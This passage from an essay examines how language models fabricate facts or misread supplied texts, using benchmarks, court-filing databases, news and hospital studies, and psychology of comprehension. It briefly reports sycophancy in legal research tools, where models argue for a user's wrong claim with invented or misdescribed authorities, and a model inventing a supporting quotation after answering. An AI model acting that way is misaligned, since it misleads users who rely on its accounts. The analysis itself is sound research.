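On Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, the noise test caught 77% of such inventions in answers to general questions and 99% in biographies. A common alternative, asking the model again and checking for inconsistencies, caught only 6% and 68%, because a model can repeat the same invention each time. Outsiders can't run the noise test on ChatGPT. Like the perplexity check in *Reading Subtext*, the test also can't prove that a text was absent from the training data.

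### With and without the book

Step 2 is to ask the question several times, in different words, without giving the model the book, and to let it decline to answer. If the book might have been in the training data, a wrong answer could still be a failure of recall.

A right answer at this stage is a warning that the model may have seen the book or a review, or that the question may give too much away. A guesser can score 50% on "Did Ines or Tomas burn the account book?" but not on "Who burned the account book?"

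Step 3 is to repeat the question with the same wording and settings, but with the whole book in the context. As with the CL-bench tasks, comparing the two answers shows whether supplying the text helps, but not what causes any remaining error.

Step 4 is to check that the book contains the answer. Google researchers introduced the term "sufficient context" for a text with enough information to support an answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the text is sufficient, a wrong answer means the model failed to use it. If it isn't, the model should usually decline. The simplest check is to have a few people answer from the text alone and mark the passages they relied on. For example, if the uploaded file stops at chapter 18, they may find that blaming Tomas is the best reading the text supports.

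Whether a text gives enough information also depends on the reader. The harbour log is enough for a sailor, but perhaps not for someone who has never heard of a harbour bar.

### Changing one thing at a time

In step 5, evaluators supply only the missing background fact, here a note that a harbour's bar is the sandbank at its entrance. If the answer then changes from Tomas to Ines, the model could draw the conclusion but had not used that fact.

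The note might also have helped just by drawing attention to the log. To check this, the evaluator can replace the note with one of similar length that mentions the bar without explaining it. If the new note works equally well, the model probably knew what a bar was and had overlooked the entry. If neither note helps, the evaluator can then give the model only the relevant passages, so it doesn't have to search the book.

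In Step 6, evaluators change details in the text so that the correct answer changes too. In an edited copy, the log puts Tomas ashore all night and the doctor mentions burns on Tomas's hands instead of Ines's, so the answer should change from Ines to Tomas. A model that still says Ines is relying on something other than these passages, perhaps a general expectation that narrators lie. If a model says Tomas for both versions, it probably didn't use the log to get the edited one right.

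The evaluator should also make an irrelevant change, such as repainting the ferry, and check that the answer stays the same. This step shows which details the answer depends on, but not that the model reasoned soundly from them. A careless edit can also contradict another part of the book.

Step 7 is to ask the model for the passage that supports its answer, then search the book for that quotation. If the quotation is genuine and relevant but the conclusion is wrong, this suggests that the model found the passage but failed to understand it. If the quotation is genuine but irrelevant, this suggests that the model failed to find the right passage. This step is the weakest because a model can produce an answer first and then find or invent a quotation to support it, as GPT-4o did with the thriller *Safe and Sound*.

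The table gives the diagnosis that each pattern of results supports.

| Answer without the book | Answer with the book | Further result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented uncle | Ines | Tomas in the edited copy | Missing knowledge, plus guessing |
| "I don't know" | Ines | Tomas in the edited copy | Missing knowledge, correctly admitted |
| Ines, every time | Ines | Still Ines in the edited copy | Earlier exposure, a clue in the question or a general expectation |
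| Not Ines | Tomas | Ines after the note explaining the bar, but not after the other note | Missing background knowledge |
| Not Ines | Tomas | Ines when given only the relevant passages | Failed search, or confusion caused by the rest of the book |
| Not Ines | Tomas | Still Tomas with those passages and the explanation, although it quotes the log correctly | Failure to draw the conclusion |
| Not Ines | An invented uncle | The supporting quotation is not in the book | Fabrication despite having the text |
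| Not Ines | Tomas | Careful human readers disagree about the answer | None, because the text is insufficient or open to dispute |

The sixth pattern is the best evidence of poor comprehension. But one run of each step proves little. A model that gets a question right half the time, whatever the evaluator does, has a 25% chance of being wrong before a hint and right after it. Evaluators therefore need to run each step several times and use many questions.

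### Questions sorted by type of error

PRISM takes a different approach and sorts the questions before any model answers them. It has 9,448 questions in four groups:

- Missing knowledge (2,078 questions) covers specialist, invented, recent or private subjects.
- Wrong knowledge (1,933) covers common misconceptions, conflicting versions of a fact and people who share a name.
- Reasoning (2,995) includes logic, mathematics, programming and summaries.
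- Instruction-following (2,442) tests rules such as a word limit or a required language.

Wu and colleagues started with 33,334 candidate questions from existing tests, exams, reference works and synthetic material. Language models standardised the questions, looked for evidence, assigned each to a group and scored its quality. A panel of 80 specialists then reviewed the questions that passed, judging among other things whether each question's main difficulty matched its label.

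The researchers tested 24 models. The table shows error rates for five of them, which can include partial credit on open-ended questions.

| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9% | 18.0% | 28.3% | 14.3% |
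| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 25.5% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

Reasoning had the highest error rate for 23 of the 24 models. Models that ranked well in one group often ranked well in another, but not reliably. The rank correlation was 0.68 between wrong knowledge and reasoning, 0.48 between missing knowledge and reasoning, and 0.26 between wrong knowledge and instructions.

The groups also responded differently to training. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems, its error rate fell from 95% to 89% in mathematics but rose from 12% to 30% for missing knowledge and from 35% to 62% for instructions. This suggests that improving one ability doesn't necessarily improve the others, though narrow training may simply have damaged a small model.

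Sorting questions in advance prevents evaluators from adjusting the diagnosis to fit the answers. But the label then describes the question rather than the error, even though whether a fact is missing depends on the model. One model may never have stored a singer's birthplace, another may have stored the wrong town, and a third may have stored the right town but fail to recall it. PRISM gives the question the same label in all three cases and has no separate group for failed recall.

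PRISM's groups may also not measure what their names imply. On questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions that PRISM places under missing knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26% and the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B scored 71%. The smaller model is unlikely to know more science, so the scores probably depend on something else, such as the form of the answer or how readily the model declines to answer.

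The reasoning group also mixes different skills. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88% on drawing conclusions from a passage and 86% on summaries, but 53% on mathematics. Its reasoning error rate of 19.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well it reads.

### Does good recall go with faithful reading?

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite measures recall and use of a document separately. Its Parametric test has 2,104 factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer is in Wikipedia, and five open models had all failed every question. In the Grounding test, the model writes a long answer using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. The answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or doesn't properly address the request. (Two further tests cover images and web search.)

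| Model | Recall (Parametric) | Use of a document (Grounding) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 62.1% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 29.3% |

A model's recall score poorly predicts its grounding score. Across the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.28. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on recall and fourteenth on grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on recall and second on grounding.

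The correlation may be low partly because some models decline more often, which lowers their recall score. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the Parametric questions and scored only 16%, although it answered half of the questions it attempted correctly. But counting only attempted questions raises the correlation to just 0.34. With 15 models, many from the same few developers, the true relationship could be much stronger or absent.

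In later results, different models also led on the two tests. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), in March 2026 GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on Parametric with 78.9%. Newer models have since replaced both.

The Grounding test measures faithfulness to the document more than demanding kinds of comprehension. Its designers told question writers to avoid questions that require logical reasoning, analysis of tone or interpretation of an author's intent. A model could therefore score well and still believe Ines. It could also fail without misreading anything if it added a true fact from memory that the document doesn't mention.

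### What can spoil a diagnosis

Reviews and summaries are a particular problem with published novels. If a reviewer reveals that the narrator of *The Salt Ledger* lies, a model trained on the review could blame Ines without understanding the log. Step 2 can miss this, for the reason Karpinska and colleagues gave about closed-book tests. Questions about minor incidents that reviewers seldom mention are safer.

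Some questions are also easy to answer without any knowledge of the text. For its web search test, FACTS dropped the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A stronger model might still know some of those that remained. Another option is to keep such questions and correct the score. Suppose a model gets a share g of the questions right without the text and a share s right with it. If it keeps its earlier right answers, its success rate on the others is:

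r = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g)

A model that scores 50% without the text and 80% with it has r = 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, so the 80% score overstates how well it reads. The correction is rough, because a text can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, and the questions it could already answer may be easier than the rest.

Disputed readings are harder to handle. A reader might argue that Tomas paid someone to start the fire before he sailed. If the book leaves that open, the evaluator has to accept both answers or drop the question. PRISM's reviewers checked whether a question had two equally reasonable interpretations. For the FACTS search test, three people had to agree that each answer was the only correct one. Such checks make the marking more reliable, but they tend to remove questions about subtext, where misreading is most likely.

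### Judges that miss small errors

Language models grade many of these tests, and they can miss the kind of small error that a diagnosis depends on. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,001 answers from the Reddit forum r/AskScience. A language model made each answer false by reversing a statement or replacing a term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA", and people checked the results. Nine models then judged whether answers contained an error.

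GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 67% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 60% when it saw the true and false versions side by side and had to pick the false one, but three of the nine models did slightly or clearly better at this comparison.

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B was also right 67% of the time. It caught 90% of the false answers, but its scores imply that it rejected more than half of the true ones. GPT-4o mini was right 62% of the time and caught only 41% of the false answers, but it rejected fewer than one in five true ones. The same model would therefore look like a poor reader when judged by Llama and a good one when judged by GPT-4o mini.

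A judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the error. When asked to point out a replaced term, GPT-4o located it 47% of the time. Of the wrong locations chosen by the Gemma and Llama models, 61% were unrelated to the actual error and were often just prominent scientific words.

These models are dated, and current ones probably do better. The judges also had no source text, so they had to rely on their own knowledge of the science. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to a weakness in linking words to meaning that larger models share, but some of the judges may have lacked the relevant facts. A judge given the novel's text has an easier task, at least in principle.

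The FACTS judges did have the documents, and they still made many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, of which 252 were faithful to the document and 68 were not. The published scores imply these counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
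| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |

Faithful answers made up 79% of the total, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 79% of the time but caught no errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge, and Cheng and colleagues used a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful answers.

FACTS averages the two judges' verdicts. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model that never departed from its document would still score only about 78% on Grounding. This is a rough estimate, because the rates probably vary between models, but it suggests that some of the failures the test records are errors by the judges.

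Literary texts pose the same problem, as the generous marks in *Reading Subtext* and Qwen's full marks for an invented vinyl record in LALA showed. Evaluators can avoid much of it by asking questions with short, fixed answers. In Step 6, a simple program can check whether the answer changed from Ines to Tomas. For longer answers, people need to mark a sample, and the evaluator should report how many errors the automated judge missed and how many it wrongly reported.

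## Which failure turns up in courts, newsrooms and hospitals?

When a chatbot makes a mistake in everyday use, there is often no record of what text it had to work from. But courts, broadcasters and hospitals have collected many such mistakes, and some of their records group them into types that roughly match fabrication and misreading.

### Court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

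The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database includes rulings in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Mata* is known for its invented cases, but Charlotin counts seven misrepresentations of case law and one false quotation as well as ten fabrications.

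The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. The legal data company Vaquill AI recorded a total of 2,184 on 12 October, so the database grew by 150 in the next six weeks. At most 117 of those cases can be from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 belong to earlier quarters, whose counts are still rising.

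Charlotin also tags each ruling with the types of error it mentions. The table totals these tags for 50 rulings from late April and early May 2026 and another 50 from late May.

| Type of error | 22 April to 6 May | 19 to 29 May | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, laws or other material | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Real cases or laws misrepresented | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| False quotations | 12 | 14 | 26 |
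| No type given | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The columns add up to more than the number of rulings because one ruling can mention several types. Invention appeared in about twice as many rulings as misrepresentation. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) gives the same order for 719 earlier cases, with invented citations first, then misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

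The number of rulings involving misrepresentation rose from 15 to 28 within a month. That is more than chance would usually produce, but a month is too short for chatbots to have changed so much. Charlotin uses some automatic tagging, so a change in the tagging might explain the rise.

Of the 43 rulings that mentioned a misrepresented case or law, 39 also mentioned something invented. Careless filings may tend to contain both, or an invented case may prompt the court to check the other citations more closely. If the second explanation is right, a brief that misdescribes real cases but invents nothing may never get that closer check.

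A misrepresented case may not be a misreading either, because ChatGPT may have described the decision from memory. The records seldom show whether it had the text. Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and only 117 of them included the name of the AI tool. The 43 rulings may therefore contain few misreadings, and some of the false quotations could come from a model that had the real wording and changed it.

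### Legal research tools

A 2024 study asked general chatbots about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Companies also sell lawyers more specialised tools that search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which in principle removes any need to invent a case.

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools in 2024, including products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it invented an authority or was "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a real source that did not support the claim. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. These figures are now out of date, and they can be compared only loosely with those for the general chatbots because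 the two studies used different questions and definitions.

One of the four types of error the Stanford researchers identified was sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) explains that a model asked to support an incorrect legal claim will often argue for it with invented or misdescribed authorities. This may be a particular problem for lawyers, who often look for a case to support a conclusion they have already chosen. A model could understand a decision and still misdescribe it to suit the request.

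Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The GPT-4o models invented the fewest cases even though they cited the least-known ones, so citing obscure cases doesn't explain the rise.

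This result doesn't fit well with Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent fall in court cases, although models released since GPT-5.1 may have improved. It also covers only citations to nonexistent cases and citations that pair one case's name with another's reference number. A real case cited for something that isn't in it would have counted as correct.

### Answers about the news

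In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and covered 14 languages.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of any size in 81%. The EBU (2025) reports serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%.

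The EBU and BBC found sourcing problems more often than accuracy problems in assistants' answers, but much of the difference comes from Gemini. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers and in under 25% of each other assistant's. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, slightly below the overall rate for accuracy problems.

Neither category corresponds to fabrication or misreading. An answer that cites no source has a sourcing problem but may be entirely true. When an assistant attributes a claim to a BBC article that doesn't contain it, the error is a misreading if the assistant had opened the article and a fabrication if it hadn't. Outdated information may be neither, because the assistant may have faithfully repeated an old article.

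Chatbots' answers improved somewhat during 2025. In a BBC study published that February, 51% of answers about BBC news had significant problems. ASIS International reports that the figure in the later study was 37%.

Two checks from 2026 tested chatbots on false claims that were already circulating. In January, the company NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about 10 false news claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images, wars and the royal family. It got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on the false claims it asked about.

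A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a website hasn't invented or misread anything. A correction was online by Full Fact's second round of questions, so a lack of accurate information on the web can't fully explain the errors. The models may have missed the correction, or found it but given another source more weight.

Journalists' own use of AI has produced clearer fabrications. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter who lost a job after publishing quotations invented by AI. It also mentions a book about AI and truth in which *The New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations.

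### Summaries of patients' records

Hospitals are a better place to look for misreading, because an assistant that summarises a patient's record has at least part of the record to work from. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) studied one such tool, Epic IP Insights, which produced 706 summaries in a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results.

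The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into separate facts and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 facts in a typical summary.

Doctors had checked the detector's results for only five summaries, which contained 295 facts, and disagreed with nine of the results. Assuming the same rate of mistakes elsewhere, the true figure would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed errors.

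Yesil Science concludes that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight facts. But the figure doesn't separate fabrications from misreadings, such as a summary that turns a suspected heart attack into a definite one. A doctor would want to know which kind of error is more common.

The other widely repeated result is that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes contain a lot of repetition, so this doesn't mean that the tool overlooked 94% of what mattered. The software may also never have given the other notes to the model, so the figure doesn't show poor comprehension. Leaving notes out could still cause serious errors. Suppose one note records that a patient takes a blood thinner, and a later, unused note records that a doctor stopped it. A summary could then match the notes the model had but wrongly list the drug as current.

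### Does search leave mostly misreadings?

Giving a model documents almost inevitably changes its mix of errors, because a model can't misread a text it doesn't have. For example, a chatbot might invent 30 facts in 100 answers. With a search tool, it might invent five and misread its sources ten times. Misreadings would then make up two-thirds of its errors, even though the total had halved. So a growing share of misreadings doesn't show that models have become worse readers.

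The courts show signs of such a shift. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). However, search hasn't stopped chatbots from inventing cases. Five of the 100 rulings in the table name a legal research product, and all five involved invented cases, while only two also involved misrepresentation. Five rulings are very few, and a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to blame a respected product rather than a free chatbot.

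The court records may also give a distorted picture, because some errors are easier to catch. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a free online lookup can expose an invented case, but only a careful reading of the decision can show that someone has misrepresented it. The effect on the counts is roughly:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (chance of noticing an invention ÷ chance of noticing a misrepresentation)

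The table's ratio of inventions to misrepresentations is 84 to 43, or about 2 to 1, but nobody knows how much more likely judges are to notice an invention than a misrepresentation. If they are twice as likely, the two errors are about equally common. If they are four times as likely, misrepresentation is about twice as common as invention.

Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them with access to a legal database. GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresentations and 95% of the altered quotations. Most weaker models found over 80% of the invented cases but only around half of the errors in content. The systems also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so an automatic checker's error count can be much too high.

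Counting errors without waiting for someone to notice them avoids part of this problem. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. But this method, too, finds only fabrications, because a computer can search for a missing title far more easily than it can judge whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

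Lawyers' own checks could distort the records in the opposite direction. A lawyer who looks up every citation before filing will remove the invented cases but may leave the misdescribed ones. If more lawyers do this, misrepresentation will make up a larger share of the errors in court records even if chatbots make the same errors as before. This shift would look the same as one caused by better search tools.

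Something similar has happened after filing. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that a brief's quotations from real cases were made up. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the legal claims they were meant to support. The court called this a coverup.

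Briefs that come straight from a model don't go through this filtering. The legal AI company Harvey recently tested models on writing them, in part with a tool for searching real case law. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases involved were real, which fits the idea that invention is less of a problem when a model can search. But few of these errors are clearly misreadings. A model can read a decision correctly and still miss that a later court set it aside, and conceding a point unnecessarily is bad judgement about the client's case.

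## Does misreading show that a model does not comprehend?

Anyone who finishes *The Salt Ledger* thinking that Tomas burned the account book has misread it. Many people would conclude from this error that a chatbot can't comprehend a novel, though hardly anyone would conclude the same about a person. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a theory of comprehension has to supply it. One way to test such a theory is to check whether it would count the same error by a person as a lack of comprehension.

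### What readers add to a text

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished a reader's representation of what a text states, which he called the textbase, from the reader's model of the situation it describes. A good textbase of *The Salt Ledger* includes the log entry that puts "T." over the bar at dusk and the doctor's mention of burns on Ines's hands, while a reader with a good situation model pictures Tomas out at sea as Ines puts the book in the fire. No sentence describes that scene, so readers must build it partly from what they know about harbours and burns. This makes knowledge and comprehension hard to separate, even in people.

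In 1972, the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson had people read passages that made little sense without a title or picture. One, reprinted in Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." It is about washing clothes, and people remembered more of it if they knew that before reading. Another passage describes a man who uses balloons to lift a loudspeaker to a high window. People who saw a picture of the scene before reading recalled an average of 8.0 of its 14 ideas. Those who saw the picture only afterward recalled 3.6, no more than those who never saw it.

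Presumably everyone in the experiment knew how to wash clothes. They failed to comprehend because they didn't connect the words to what they knew, not because they lacked knowledge or were generally unable to understand.

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, divided 64 junior high school students into four groups of 16, according to whether they read well or badly and whether they knew a lot or a little about baseball. Each student silently read an account of half an inning, acted it out with figures and retold it in words. The students later summarised the game and sorted sentences from the passage by importance.

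Students who knew baseball did better on every measure, and the benefit did not detectably depend on reading ability. Weak readers who knew the game did better than strong readers who didn't. However, with only 16 students per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in how much weak and strong readers gained from knowing the game. Seidenberg (2020), in *Some context on context*, also warns against relying on simplified second-hand accounts of the study.

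A strong reader who has never watched baseball may put a runner on the wrong base because they don't know the rules, not because they read poorly. A model that mistakes a harbour bar (a sandbank) for a pub might also lack knowledge rather than comprehension. But large models have trained on so much text that missing general knowledge is seldom a good explanation.

Human readers also alter what seems strange to them. In the early twentieth century, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale, and retell it from memory. In their versions, canoes became boats and seal hunting became fishing. These changes resemble the corrections that models silently make to altered articles. But some of them may come from faulty memory rather than misreading, because Bartlett's readers, unlike a model with the text in its context, no longer had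 the tale in front of them.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that it was Noah who took them. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that people in the 1981 experiment fell for 52.3% of such questions, although they had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be faulty.

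People might notice a mistake in a question and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them faulty, and always included "can't say" as an option. The students still fell for an average of 9.7 of the faulty questions.

Some of the students may not have known the facts. The researchers tested other students from the same university, who could supply the correct name or term only about 70% of the time. At that rate, missing knowledge would account for at most about six of the 9.7 errors. In later experiments, the chance to win or lose money reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main cause either.

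A common explanation is that people check only whether a question roughly matches what they remember. Moses fits well enough because he is a biblical figure, but the illusion disappears if the question names Nixon. Song and Schwarz (2008) found in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that the illusion also weakens when the question is in a hard-to-read font. The font made people rely less on the first answer that came to mind, but it also made them less likely to get the correct version of the question right.

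In these results, half the students failed to take in one word of a simple question on one occasion, which doesn't show that they can't comprehend such questions. A model's misreading likewise usually shows that it did not fully understand a particular passage at a particular moment. But a single error is weak evidence that the model can't understand such passages, just as it would be for a student.

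Older models also fell for these questions. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 did so 72% of the time. One question asked who designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid", and the tempting answer was Antoni Gaudí, although the church is in Barcelona. In a similar test in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), early ChatGPT could reply "wrong" to a faulty question. ChatGPT gave that reply more often when a question called Snoopy a cat than when it correctly called him a dog, so it noticed at least some errors.

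A question's assumptions can still mislead newer models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests how accuracy changes as questions take a claim more firmly for granted. With reasoning off, the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 73% at the lowest level of presupposition to 16% at the highest. With medium reasoning, it fell from 79% to 30%. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 8B more, raising its accuracy at the highest level from 37% to 55%.

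### Riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, report that models have given this answer even when the riddle says the mother died. They compare this with the Moses illusion, because in both cases a familiar question triggers a familiar answer too quickly.

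In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave the same problems to nine models and 100 people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and made a version of each that needed no trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

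| | Real riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly | Used a trick on real riddles | Used a trick on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Models tended to find tricks that weren't there, while people tended to miss real ones. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the models responded to how a problem looked instead of working out what it required. Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Some models could complete many of the riddles almost word for word from the first 40% of the text. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve the altered version of it.

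The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew. People who know a riddle by heart might make the same mistake as the models, just as people who know the story of the Ark overlook the substitution of Moses for Noah. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided looking for a trick in most of the altered riddles, so the weakness varies between models.

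Other comparisons between models and people give mixed results. *When Context Misleads* (2026) examines Dutch texts in which a word such as "again" doesn't fit what came before, but the context can make it seem to fit. The models' estimates of how unexpected each word was followed the same pattern as people's eye movements and judgements. By contrast, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that models consistently favoured plausible meanings over the meaning required by the grammar of complicated sentences. People often settle for a "good enough" reading too, but in this study plausibility affected them inconsistently.

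### Explaining a concept but failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that there may be reason to judge a model's errors differently if they are unlike any that people make. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it offers "soft" as a rhyme for "out", but when then asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly says they don't.

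Their theory starts from how exams work. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a good exam catches them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus. Let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have:

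if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly (f ≠ f\*). The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just facades.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, all now out of date, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example of it, and equally often when editing one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

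The researchers also asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, and separately asked them which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while the small reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. In a broader automatic test, however, the marks o3-mini gave its own answers differed from the expected marks about a third of the time.

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept don't fail in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of mistakes they think people would not make, but they don't measure how people do on the same tasks. The claim is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for the psychology tasks, where the models had to recognise biases in Reddit posts that experts had labelled. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether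 a particular post shows it.

Students can recite a definition without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter keystone that required a correct definition and several correctly classified examples. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This result answers the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test, but it doesn't replace a comparison with people.

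The definition also doesn't allow for slips, because it requires f to equal f\* for every possible example. A poet who explains rhyme perfectly but once writes a bad rhyme would fail. To avoid this, the theory has to treat the error as a lapse that doesn't reflect the poet's real interpretation. It would then need a reason not to make the same allowance for a model.

Grzankowski and colleagues separate competence, the ability itself, from performance, how well the ability shows on a given occasion. A failure is evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Miscounted letters, for example, can be explained by the way models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. A model that works with text might also rhyme badly because it does not hear the words.

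### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Some philosophers and linguists think the pattern of errors is irrelevant to whether a model comprehends. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the language, so on this view no amount of text is enough for a system to learn meaning.

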